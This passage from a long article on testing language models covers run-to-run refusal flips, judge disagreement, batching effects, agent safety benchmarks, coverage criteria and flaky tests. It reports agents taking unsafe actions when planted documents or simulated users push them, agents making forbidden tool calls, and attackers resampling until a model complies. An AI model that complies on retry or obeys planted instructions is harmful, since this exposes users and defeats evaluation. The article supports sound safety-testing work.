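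Another language model, the judge, labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help (limited information with warnings) or full compliance. Larsen then calculated a Safety Stability Index for each request, which is the share of runs that received the commonest label:

$$\text{SSI}(p) = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here n_c is the number of answers to request p with label c, and N is the number of runs. One request for copyrighted material drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. The index measures consistency, not safety, so a model that always complied and a model that always refused would both score 1. Larsen calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8.

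As the table shows, the label changed at least once over the 20 runs for between 18% and 28% of requests, depending on the model. Many of these requests only occasionally got a different label, and between 7% and 12% of all requests were unstable.

| Model | Temperature 0 (5 runs) | 0.3 (5 runs) | 0.7 (5 runs) | 1 (5 runs) | All temperatures (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
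| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

The last column is the highest partly because 20 runs give a rare answer more chances to appear than five do. If a model complies with a request 5% of the time and otherwise refuses, five runs will show a flip about 23% of the time, and 20 runs about 64%. A flip rate therefore means little without the number of runs.

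Decisions became less consistent as the temperature rose, but the models didn't become more compliant. Full compliance was least common at a temperature of 1, where it occurred in 3.0% of answers. Larsen suggests that answers at that temperature may be less coherent, so fewer of them engage with the request at all.

Random variation helps an attacker, who can send the same request again. Larsen found 454 combinations of request and model in which the model complied fully in at least one of 20 runs. For these, an attacker would need a median of two tries. The other 87% of combinations produced no full compliance in 20 runs.

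Larsen examined how far a single run of Llama 3.1 8B can mislead a tester by comparing its label with the most common of 20 labels for the same request. The two matched 92.5% of the time. When the temperature was fixed and the reference was the most common label from five runs, they matched 98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.

These figures overstate how well a single run finds rare failures. If a model refuses a request 18 times and complies twice, a single run that ends in refusal counts as agreeing with the full set, even though it misses both failures.

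The flips were heavily concentrated in requests about copyright. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, and 100 of the 112 about copyright were unstable, with an average index of 0.57. By comparison, 22% of the 118 requests about hacking, 20% of the 30 about misinformation and none of the 15 about self-harm were unstable. Larsen attributes the difference to models having clear guidance on self-harm, while it's less obvious whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm. A test with fewer copyright requests would probably have found a lower overall flip rate, so the 18% to 28% range is a poor guide to how consistently a model handles requests on other subjects, such as weapons.

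### When the judge causes the flip

If a judge gives different labels to two answers that do the same thing, the tester will record a flip even though the model's decision didn't change. Larsen could estimate the size of this problem because two judges labelled some of the same answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku produced the labels for the table above, and Llama 3.1 70B produced those for the single-run figures.

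The two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of the 35,005 answers that both had labelled. That sounds high, but most answers were refusals. Two judges who assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as these two, would agree about 71% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.891 - 0.712}{1 - 0.712} \approx 0.62$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judges agreed much less about the answers that matter most for safety. Haiku labelled 2,915 answers as full compliance. The Llama judge gave the same label to only 1,417 of them and labelled 940 of the rest as refusals. The flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B was 27.3% with Haiku as the judge and 32% with the Llama judge.

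Haiku's labels were also inconsistent. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 gave five character-for-character identical answers to 154 of the requests, but Haiku gave mixed labels to the answers for 9 of those requests. These 9 are among the 81 flips that Larsen counted for Qwen 2.5 at temperature zero, though Qwen 2.5 can't have caused them.

The true number is probably higher, because this check only works when all five answers match exactly. If Haiku was equally inconsistent on the remaining requests, its noise alone would produce about 51 of the 81 flips. The same check on Llama 3.1 8B found mixed labels for only 1 of 643 requests, so one model's noise rate can't be used to estimate another's. Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably added to its inconsistency. A language model used as a judge has the same sources of variation as the model under test.

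Some flips are also counted only because there are three labels. Across the four models, an average of 24.9% of requests flipped between refusal, partial help and full compliance. That average falls to 17.8% if partial help counts as compliance and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal. By Haiku's labels, about one request in nine drew full compliance in some runs and partial help or refusal in others.

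*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared the results from different judges. Measurements of over-refusal, where a model turns down a harmless request, hardly depended on the judge, with a correlation of 0.990. For harmful compliance in borderline answers, the correlation was only 0.356. A small change of wording is also most likely to change the label on borderline answers, so judge error and real flips tend to affect the same requests.

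Faults in the test setup can also look like changes in a model's safety decisions. An early draft of *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) reported that Claude had a "42% stochastic refusal rate". The researchers withdrew the figure because they had counted capacity failures on Anthropic's servers as refusals.

### Flips caused by batching

The seeds in Larsen's test had no effect at temperature zero, but Llama 3.1 8B still gave five identical texts for only 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 17.6%. The likely cause is rounding that varies with the batch. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured the effect of batching on safety decisions directly, by using greedy decoding and changing how the server grouped requests. The paper combines four studies, labelled A to D.

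Study A tested three small models (1 to 3 billion parameters) with batches of up to 32 requests. It compared the labels the same prompt received under different batch conditions. Some prompts tested safety, and others tested knowledge and reasoning as a control, because batching might change any answer, not just refusals.

In automated scoring, 0.51% of safety labels changed, compared with 0.14% of capability labels. This looked like evidence that batching disturbs refusals in particular. In a smaller repeat, on prompts chosen to be more sensitive, the rates were 1.68% for safety labels and 0.42% for capability labels.

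Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent flips and found a real change of behaviour in only 17. The other 46 were scoring errors. In some, the model had refused both times in different words, and the software had labelled the two refusals differently. Correcting for these errors lowered the estimated rate to about 0.16%, or roughly one comparison in 600. Only one person did the reading, so the corrected rate is uncertain, but most of the apparent flips came from scoring errors.

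Study B repeated the comparison on 15 models, with 127,224 records, and the difference between safety and capability disappeared. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The rate at which safety labels changed ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and a model's type of safety training didn't predict its rate. The best predictor was how often batching changed the text at all, which had a correlation of 0.909 with this rate.

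Kadadekar recommends using changes in wording between runs as an easily measured warning sign before a model is deployed. The advice is sensible, but the correlation may be partly an artefact of the scoring. Study B scored every answer automatically, and a model that rewords its answers more often gives the scorer more chances to misclassify a refusal. These errors could also inflate the 2.39%.

In Study C, Kadadekar tested whether it matters which other requests share the batch. He kept the batch at eight requests, varied the others in five ways, and found no overall effect in 14,250 records. This rules out only a large effect, because the smallest difference the test could detect was 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected rate from Study A. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had run together. If many ran separately, the test would have missed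 a real effect.

Together, the studies don't show that batching generally pushes models towards unsafe answers. In Study C, 28 of the 31 flips that Kadadekar counted by direction went towards the unsafe answer, an imbalance too large to attribute to chance. But in Study B, 159 of 240 flips went the other way, from compliance to refusal.

Study D tested whether batch-dependent arithmetic caused the label changes. Kadadekar reran 55 cases from Study A whose labels had changed, using one type of GPU, first with ordinary vLLM and then with its batch-invariant mode. With ordinary vLLM, 22 of the labels flipped again and 33 didn't. In batch-invariant mode, no label flipped and no text changed. This is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused those 22 flips. It doesn't show how common such flips are, because every case had already flipped once.

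### How the two effects compare

Larsen's headline figure for sampling, 18% to 28%, is the share of requests that flipped at least once in many runs, while Kadadekar's 0.16% for batching is the share of individual comparisons that flipped. The Safety Stability Index allows a fairer comparison, because subtracting it from 1 gives the share of runs whose label differs from the most common one.

| Measurement | Share of runs or comparisons with a different label |
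|---|---|
| Larsen, temperature 1, average for each model | 3.6% to 7.4% |
| Larsen, temperature 0, average for each model | 1.4% to 3.3% |
| Kadadekar, Study A, automated scoring | 0.51% |
| Kadadekar, Study A, after the manual check | about 0.16% |

In Larsen's data, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased this share by a factor of about 1.7 to 5, depending on the model. The real difference is probably larger, because the temperature-zero figures include judge noise unrelated to batching. Kadadekar's rate is lower still, but the two studies used different models, prompts and labels, so dividing one figure by the other does not give a measured ratio.

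Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) also found few flips at temperature zero. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, they sent 370 harmful prompts five times each to two hosted models, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The wording differed in 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeats, but neither model changed from a safe answer to an unsafe one on any prompt. With 370 prompts, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as 1%.

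Zhou and colleagues also rewrote each prompt in four ways that kept its meaning, such as translating it into Chinese. For one model 6.2% of the prompts, and for the other 9.2%, went from safe to unsafe in at least one version. At temperature zero, rewording a request changed the decision far more often than repeating it.

As with the AIME problems, small variations can still change the score on a short test. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each condition. Their main measure was the gap between the two refusal rates, which changed by 1 to 6 percentage points when they reran a condition.

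### Evidence from frontier models

Neither Larsen nor Kadadekar tested any of the most capable models available. Larsen's largest model had 12 billion parameters, and most of Kadadekar's were smaller. Both ran the models without the filters that companies add to commercial products. They each worked alone. Larsen relied entirely on judge models for the labels, and Kadadekar was the only person who read the 63 cases. Other researchers ran larger commercial models repeatedly in 2026, though few set out to measure variation between runs.

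The best models responded very consistently to clearly harmful requests. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 15 such requests about biology to 19 models, five times each at a temperature of 0.7. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, refused all 75 times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 72 times. A model that refused all 75 times could still have a failure rate of nearly 5%.

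All the refusals from Anthropic's models in this test came from a content filter in the company's service. A filter that blocks a request gives the same result regardless of which tokens the model would have sampled, so these results are weak evidence of how consistent the models are without the filter. The same service was also consistent on 141 prompts ranging from harmless to risky. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed on only 6 of 703 matched trials, so neither can have varied much at random.

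Other models varied more on less clear-cut requests. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), researchers asked models to score a pseudo-scientific statement about human genetics. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 6 of 20 runs, and in 3 of 20 in a later retest, although the settings were supposed to be deterministic. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 runs. These results cover only one prompt.

Agents' behaviour also varied between runs. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in workplace scenarios where a simulated user or a planted document tries to make the agent break its rules. GPT-5.6 Sol took an unsafe action in 3% of scenarios when each was run once. When each was run ten times, it did so at least once in 11% of scenarios. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share rose from 5% to 18%.

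If every scenario had carried the same 3% risk, ten runs of each would have exposed failures in about 26% of scenarios. The lower figure for GPT-5.6 Sol means that its failures were concentrated in certain scenarios, much as Larsen's flips were concentrated in copyright requests. The simulated user is also a language model and adapts to what the agent does, so the runs weren't exact repeats, and part of the variation came from the simulated user.

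*BARC-Bench*, by Li, Luu and colleagues (2026), tests the most recent models on 110 ordinary office tasks, each with a hidden risk. In one, the agent has to schedule a meeting about an employee's departure without revealing the news in a shared calendar. Each model attempted each task five times. GPT-6 Astra was safe in all five attempts on 80 tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 on 41. The published figures for these two models don't separate the tasks a model always failed from those it failed only sometimes.

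Two other models' results did change between attempts. Gemini 3.8 Flash was safe every time on 26 tasks and at least once on 51, so its result changed on 25 tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro was safe every time on 10 tasks and at least once on 57, so its result changed on 47, or 43% of the test. If a tester had run each task only once, DeepSeek V4-Pro's rank would have depended partly on luck.

These rates are higher than ordinary office work would produce, because Li and colleagues kept only tasks on which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, usually failed. Judge error probably also accounts for some of the changes. The judge agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 90% of the 300 attempts checked, which were by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. If its errors were random, about 41% of tasks would have at least one wrong label among their five attempts. A judge is more likely to repeat the same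 mistake on the same task, which would produce fewer false changes, but nobody has measured how many of the 47 are real.

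## Structural coverage when behaviour is not written in code

Running the same prompt many times shows how often a model's decision changes, but it does not reveal behaviour that nobody has thought to test. In ordinary software, testers look for untested behaviour by measuring structural coverage, the share of a program's code that their tests run. This relies on assumption 2, that the program has a finite structure to measure against.

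### Statement, branch and condition coverage

Suppose an aircraft's software raises the spoilers, the wing panels that help slow the aircraft after landing. It should do so when the pilot has armed them (A) and either the wheels are spinning (B) or the landing gear is carrying weight (C). The code contains one decision with three conditions: if A and (B or C), raise the spoilers.

Statement coverage is the share of the program's statements that the tests execute. A single test in which the spoilers rise executes both the decision and the instruction that follows it, so it reaches 100% statement coverage. But that test doesn't check whether the spoilers stay down when they should. Branch coverage, or decision coverage, requires every decision to come out both true and false, which takes at least two tests here.

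Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome while the others stay the same. *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) shows that four tests are enough for a decision of the same form, although its three conditions have eight combinations.

| Test | A | B | C | Spoilers rise? |
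|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | false | true | no |
| 2 | true | true | false | yes |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 4 isolate A because only A changes between them. Tests 2 and 3 isolate B, and tests 3 and 4 isolate C.

Tests 1 and 2 already achieve full branch coverage, and between them each condition is true once and false once. But if the programmer forgot C and wrote "if A and B", the faulty code would still pass both. Test 4 exposes the fault, because the spoilers stay down when they should rise.

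A decision with n independent conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, MC/DC can take 11 tests instead of 1,024.

### What aviation uses coverage for

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sorts software into levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. It requires statement coverage at level C, adds decision coverage at level B and adds MC/DC at level A.

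Engineers following the standard write their tests from the requirements, then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Code that the tests didn't reach may be a sign of unintended functions, or of gaps in the requirements or tests (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*).

For example, a programmer might have added a maintenance switch D to the spoiler code, making it "A and (B or C or D)", although no requirement mentions a switch. All four tests pass because D is off in each. The coverage measurement shows that no test has turned D on, and an engineer has to find out why. Ashmore and Banks (2021), in *The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures*, list the possible reasons: the requirements are incomplete, the software does something unnecessary, or the set of tests is incomplete.

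Ashmore and Banks point out that even full coverage doesn't guarantee correct code. Coverage is useful because it directs an engineer to a particular piece of code that someone wrote for a reason, so the engineer can read it and compare it with the requirements.

### Behaviour stored in weights

A language model's program does much the same thing for every prompt. It multiplies and adds numbers to score the possible next tokens. A request for a poem and a request for a nerve agent recipe can execute the same lines of code. The responses differ because of the text and the weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests without changing a line of the program, so a coverage tool would give the same figure before and after.

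Dmitriev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly picked input executed 100% of a neural network's code. Tests can therefore meet DO-178C's coverage target while showing almost nothing about what the network has learned. The same would be true of a model that always gave the same answer to the same input.

DO-178C allows configuration files that alter a program's behaviour without altering its code, but the developer must verify all the behaviour that results from their contents. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this practical for a small table of settings but impossible if the file holds the weights of a large network. Nobody can name the requirement that a single weight serves, as an engineer could for the maintenance switch.

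Coverage is still useful for the ordinary software around the model. For instance, servers choose kernels according to batch size. If testers send only one request at a time, coverage of the server's code can show that they never reached the branch for large batches.

### Conditions that a tester can't set

Sampling causes a separate problem. Suppose a shop's software pays a refund if the customer has an account (A) and either a language model classifies the complaint as justified (B) or a manager has approved the refund (C). The decision has the same form as the one for the spoilers, but the tester can no longer set B directly and can only write a complaint that should make the model output yes or no.

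If the model gives the intended answer in 95% of runs, the shop will refuse the refund in test 2 about one time in 20, with no change in the complaint or the code. The pairs of tests also become unreliable. Tests 3 and 4 are meant to isolate the manager's approval by keeping B false in both. If the model answers yes in test 3, the shop pays the refund in both tests, and the manager's approval seems to make no difference.

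A coverage tool wouldn't reveal any of this. It counts a branch as covered once any run has taken it, which is reasonable for deterministic code. With sampling, a branch may count as covered because of a single unusual run. The refund software could have 100% coverage even if the tester knew only one of the possible results for each complaint.

### Coverage measures for neurons

Researchers have tried to restore the method by measuring coverage of a network's neurons instead of its code. A neuron is a small unit that adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and passes on a result. In the simplest measure, neuron coverage, a neuron counts as covered if its output reaches a chosen threshold t in at least one test:

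$$\text{neuron coverage} = \frac{\text{number of neurons whose output reaches } t \text{ in some test}}{\text{number of neurons}}$$

This target is also too easy to reach. According to Sun and colleagues, a few inputs from the training data can achieve 100% coverage. They proposed four stricter criteria modelled on MC/DC, which treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons feeding into it from the previous layer as its conditions. In the networks they describe, a neuron passes on a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero, so it can be on or off much as a condition is true or false.

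The criterion closest to MC/DC requires a pair of inputs for each connection between two neurons. From one input to the other, both neurons must switch on or off, while all the others in the earlier neuron's layer stay as they were. The remaining criteria also count large changes in a neuron's value, because a network's output can change sharply without the expected neurons switching.

A small example in their paper shows how the analogy with MC/DC fails. Three neurons feed into a fourth, with weights of 2, −7 and 1.

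| Neuron | Sum for input (0.1, 0) | Sum for input (0, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 0.4 (on) | −1 (off) |
| Neuron 2 | 0 (on) | 2 (on) |
| Neuron 3 | −0.1 (off) | −1 (off) |
| Neuron 4, fed by the other three | 0.8 (on) | −14 (off) |

Of the three neurons, only neuron 1 switches, and neuron 4 switches as well, so the criterion counts the connection between them as covered. But neuron 2 caused the change. It rose from 0 to 2 and has a weight of −7, so neuron 4's sum fell to −14. Turning off neuron 1 alone would have lowered the sum from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. A neuron can change by any amount while staying on, so it can still affect the result in a way that a true-or-false condition held fixed by a tester can't.

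Sun and colleagues used their criteria to generate test images and found adversarial examples, which are nearly identical inputs that a network labels differently. Stricter criteria therefore had some practical value for image networks. The number of connections would be a serious obstacle for a language model. Each connection has its own weight, so a model with 8 billion weights has several billion connections to cover.

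Ashmore co-authored these criteria but was sceptical in an assessment written with Banks two years later. They listed four things that make coverage work for ordinary software: complete requirements, requirements that engineers can break down into small pieces, a close link between code and behaviour, and an efficient way to measure coverage. They concluded that none of these applies to neural networks. They did see other uses for the measures, such as deciding whether to collect more training data or detecting unusual patterns of neuron activity while a system is running.

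Cofer argues in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a presentation from the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace, that neural networks reach 100% coverage too easily and that measuring coverage can't detect unintended behaviour or missing requirements. Goodloe's NASA paper, *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, also calls full neuron coverage easy to achieve but not very meaningful.

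A stricter criterion could be harder to meet, but it wouldn't solve the problem of unintended behaviour. If no test has activated a neuron, an engineer can't read the neuron to find out what it is for or whether it should be there.

### Whether coverage predicts failures in language models

Most of this research used image networks. *Antidote or Placebo* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage criteria on five language models of older types, such as BERT, GPT-2, T5 and LLaMA. It examined whether inputs that make a model fail also increase its coverage, since a useful criterion should reward testers for finding failures.

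Such inputs increased coverage, but inputs altered with harmless noise increased it almost as much, with a difference of only 0.32%. Ren and colleagues conclude that coverage rose mainly because the inputs were new, and hardly at all because they caused errors. A tester who kept only the tests that raised coverage would collect many unfamiliar inputs, with little reason to expect failures among them.

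The criteria were better at measuring variety. In 26 of 33 combinations of model, task and criterion, coverage correctly reflected how widely the inputs were spread, and in 30 it reflected how many categories they came from. Using coverage to guide test generation produced slightly more inputs that made the model fail. The paper gives the increase as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another. One criterion could also give the same set of tests different scores depending on their order.

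To test whether the measures can detect redundant tests, *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, a 2024 paper, added reworded versions of queries already in the test set. Average coverage rose by about 3% under the simplest neuron measure and by 33% under one based on patterns of the most active neurons. A tester could therefore raise the score considerably on a measure like the second one by rewording existing queries.

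Zhou and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can turn a refusal into an unsafe answer, so reworded tests aren't always redundant. But a rise in coverage doesn't show which rewordings have that effect. Calculating these measures also requires access to the model's neurons, which customers of a hosted service don't have.

On this evidence, neuron coverage can help a tester notice that a set of prompts is too narrow, but it is a poor predictor of failures. These results do not justify treating 100% coverage as evidence of safety.

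### Coverage of an agent's tools

Engineers do write down some of an agent's structure. A developer decides which tools an agent may use and which other agents it may pass work to, and a tester can check whether the tests exercise each permission.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria*, turn the permissions into a checklist. One of their examples is an airline's customer service system with three agents. One receives requests, another answers common questions, and the third changes seat bookings. The last two each have a tool that the other agents must not use. The system's checklist has 13 items: three agents to reach, two permitted uses of tools, four forbidden uses, and four ways of handing over a conversation.

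To cover a forbidden use, the tester has to try to provoke it, for example by asking the receiving agent to change a seat itself. The test counts only if the record shows how the system responded, such as a refusal, a blocked call or a forbidden call. The absence of a tool call is not enough, because the request may have been unlikely to provoke one.

Across ten such systems, with a limited number of attempts for each item, the generated tests exercised 54 of 75 permitted tool uses and 36 of 48 handovers. They also exposed violations of 23 of the 248 restrictions. These violations are more useful than a neuron coverage figure, because a developer can investigate the agent and tool involved in each one.

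The other 225 restrictions are harder to interpret. One well-designed test can show that ordinary code blocks a forbidden call, but if the only barrier is an instruction to the model, the agent may follow it in one run and violate it in the next. Kahani and Bagherzadeh warn that full coverage of the checklist doesn't guarantee safety or correct answers.

The code around the model, often called the harness, also contains decisions that depend on what the model produces. It may check whether a requested payment exceeds a limit. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measured how thoroughly existing tests exercise these decisions. The tests tried every outcome of 63 of the 165 decisions that handle tool actions, and no outcome of 64 others. They tried every outcome of 15 of the 30 decisions that enforce policies.

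These gaps are avoidable because ordinary coverage methods work on harness code. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a paper from BMW and Amazon Web Services, replaces the model with a mock, a stand-in like Fowler's stubs. In the refund example, a mock would let the tester set B to true or false. The four MC/DC tests would then work again, though they would test only the shop's software and not the model's judgement.

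### Coverage of decision paths

A test with the real model can still record the path an agent takes. Bhardwaj defines a decision path as the sequence of actions and tools in one run, and decision-path coverage as the number of different paths observed divided by the estimated number of possible paths. The actual number of possible paths is usually unknown, and for an open-ended agent it may be infinite.

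To estimate it, Bhardwaj borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area when they have seen only some of them:

$$\text{estimated paths} = d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Here d is the number of different paths seen, f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If many paths appear only once, more probably remain unseen. If repeated runs produce 12 different paths, of which six appear once and three appear twice, the estimated total is 12 + 36/6 = 18, and the estimated coverage is 12/18, or 67%.

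This measure uses random variation, since rerunning the same request may reveal a new path. But the estimate can be much too low if there are many very rare paths, and a rare path may be the dangerous one. The estimate also depends on how finely the tester distinguishes actions. If the amount of money isn't part of the action, a refund of £10 and one of £10,000 count as the same path.

### Learning assurance in aviation

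For neural networks, aviation bodies propose to focus much of the scrutiny on the data and the training. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean call this learning assurance. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a process for it. Engineers write requirements and collect data to match them, then train the network and test it on data not used in training. Next they transfer the network to the aircraft's hardware and check that it still performs as required. They also check independently that the data meets the requirements and was used correctly.

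The check after the transfer addresses the risk that a model is measured under one serving configuration and deployed under another. Cima and colleagues treat it as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the transfer.

In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) ask for data that is at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate, and for evidence that a network handles inputs it hasn't seen before and tolerates disturbances. Engineers can't judge any of this until they define the conditions in which the system will operate.

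*Runway Sign Classifier*, by Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, gives an example of data requirements for a system that recognises airport signs from a camera on the aircraft. The requirements call for images from three airports, in four kinds of weather and at four times of day, with three ranges each for distance, camera height and sideways position. These categories form 1,296 combinations, and the engineers can count how many images they have in each category. The tests again have a finite structure to cover, but it describes the inputs instead of the code.

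The system also runs two different networks side by side. Different people built them, in different programming languages and with training images from different flight simulators, to make them less likely to share a mistake. A monitor compares their answers and suppresses the output if they identify different signs or place the sign in clearly different positions. With this arrangement, each network needs to meet only level D, for which DO-178C requires no structural coverage, while the whole system is intended to meet level C.

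The monitor has to balance safety against availability. Its position threshold accepts two outlines whose shared area is as little as 32% of the total area they cover. This value was chosen to keep the system available more than 95% of the time. A stricter threshold would catch more disagreements but suppress more correct answers.

These methods would be much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model. Nobody can list the kinds of prompt it will receive as neatly as the weather at three airports, and customers of a hosted model usually can't inspect its training data. Two models trained on much of the same public text may make the same mistakes, and a monitor would need to determine whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. Even for aircraft, Cofer thought the most demanding levels were achievable only for networks with a few simple numerical inputs, and not yet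 for those that interpret images.

Learning assurance also deals mainly with behaviour stored in weights, much less with random output. The networks Agogino and colleagues consider have fixed weights and don't draw their answers at random. A developer who used these methods for a language model that samples its output would still need to measure failure probabilities.

### Aviation's rules in late 2026

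The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft is unfinished. EUROCAE, which writes European standards for aviation equipment, and its American counterpart SAE International formed a joint committee in 2019 to develop it. The standard will be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. As of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, named after its half of the committee, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of December 31. Supporting documents, including one on systems that learn by trial and error, are due in June 2027.

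EASA published its first proposed rules on AI on November 10, 2025. They set general standards for AI that assists people or works alongside them. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them as of September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will adapt the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

EASA also released draft technical guidance in June 2026, extending its coverage to more automated systems and other types of AI. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still listed large language models among the emerging technologies it planned to discuss with industry.

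## Regression testing when output changes without a change in the software

In regression testing, developers rerun their existing tests after each change to a program to check that what worked before still works. This relies on assumption 3, that changed output means changed software, which fails for language models in two ways. A model's output can change when nobody has changed the software, and a provider can change the model while the customer's own code stays the same.

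### Comparing new output with stored output

The simplest regression test stores output that somebody has checked, then compares later output with it character by character. In *De-Flake Your Tests*, Ziftci and Cavalcanti describe how Google uses regression test results. Developers usually submit a change if every test passes, but they look for the reason if any test fails. Google also uses the results to decide whether to release a new version. Both uses assume that a test on unmodified code either always passes or always fails.

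Exact comparison fails with a language model even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines' Richard Feynman experiment, even a regression test that used the most common output as its expected result would have failed in 92% of runs.

A tester can choose to compare only the part of the output that matters. In the school mathematics runs by Xin and colleagues, the wording changed on more than half of the problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. Comparing final answers would remove most of the false alarms, but 33 tests would still change their result for no reason a developer could find in the code. Many outputs, such as a reply to a customer's complaint, have no short final answer to compare.

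Exact comparison still works for the ordinary code around the model. If developers replace the model with a mock, as Kohl and colleagues do, a changed output once again means that somebody changed the code.

### Flaky tests in ordinary software

Developers already had to deal with flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on the same code. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 1.5% of all test runs at Google gave a flaky result. Almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree, and 84% of the changes from pass to fail involved a flaky test. An average project had about 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before a release, so about 15 were likely to fail each time whether or not the code had a fault.

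Reported rates of flakiness vary widely. Ziftci and Cavalcanti collected figures for the share of test failures caused by flaky tests, which ranged from about 5% at Google and Microsoft to almost half at the software company Pivotal. In *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests*, Berndt, Bach and colleagues (2026) ran the existing tests of four database systems 30 times each under tightly controlled conditions. They found 13 flaky tests among 2,127 for MySQL, 13 among 19,947 for SAP HANA, and none among more than 600,000 for SQLite and DuckDB.

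As with decision flips, the number of intermittently failing tests found depends on the number of runs. Thirty runs have a 99% chance of exposing a test that fails 15% of the time, but only a 26% chance of exposing one that fails 1% of the time.

Flaky tests also tend to fail together. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) examined 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to clusters with shared causes, averaging 13.5 tests each. A developer can fix a whole cluster by repairing the shared cause. Whether a test is flaky can also depend on the project it runs in. *Cross-Project Flakiness* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 649 projects in the OpenStack family of cloud software and found 1,105 tests that were flaky in some projects and stable in others.

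### What the usual remedies hide

The common remedies for flaky tests work best when the variation comes from the test or its environment. When it comes from the model, users will see the same variation, and each remedy can hide a fault that affects them.

Many teams rerun a failed test and accept a later pass. Google lets developers mark a test as flaky, so that it reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. If a model gives a harmful answer in 20% of runs, such a test will report a failure only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), even though one user in five gets the harmful answer. An edit to the prompt that raised the failure probability from 5% to 20% would therefore almost certainly go undetected.

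Other teams quarantine flaky tests, meaning they ignore the results when deciding whether to release the software. Google has a tool that does this automatically and files a bug report. Micco warns that quarantining a test can hide a real fault in the code, such as one that depends on the timing of threads. With a language model, a quarantine tool would remove the tests on which the model is least consistent. With Larsen's requests, it would remove almost every test about copyright.

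Fixing the seed makes the random draws the same on every run. Dutta, Shi and colleagues, in *Detecting Flaky Tests in Probabilistic and Machine Learning Applications*, studied 75 repairs of flaky tests in 20 projects. In 45 cases, the cause was randomness in the algorithm under test. One test trained a program to play a simple game and required an average score above 20, which the program occasionally missed. Dutta and colleagues argue that a test with a fixed seed can miss bugs and breaks easily when the program changes.

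Both problems would affect a language model. In the earlier example of a dangerous request, the failure probability was 0.09, so about 91 seeds in 100 give a refusal. A team that always tests with one of those seeds will see a refusal every time. If someone makes a harmless edit to the prompt, that seed may produce the dangerous answer even though the failure probability has hardly changed. Dutta and colleagues built a tool, FLASH, that instead runs each test with many different seeds until the spread of results settles. It found 11 flaky tests that nobody had reported.

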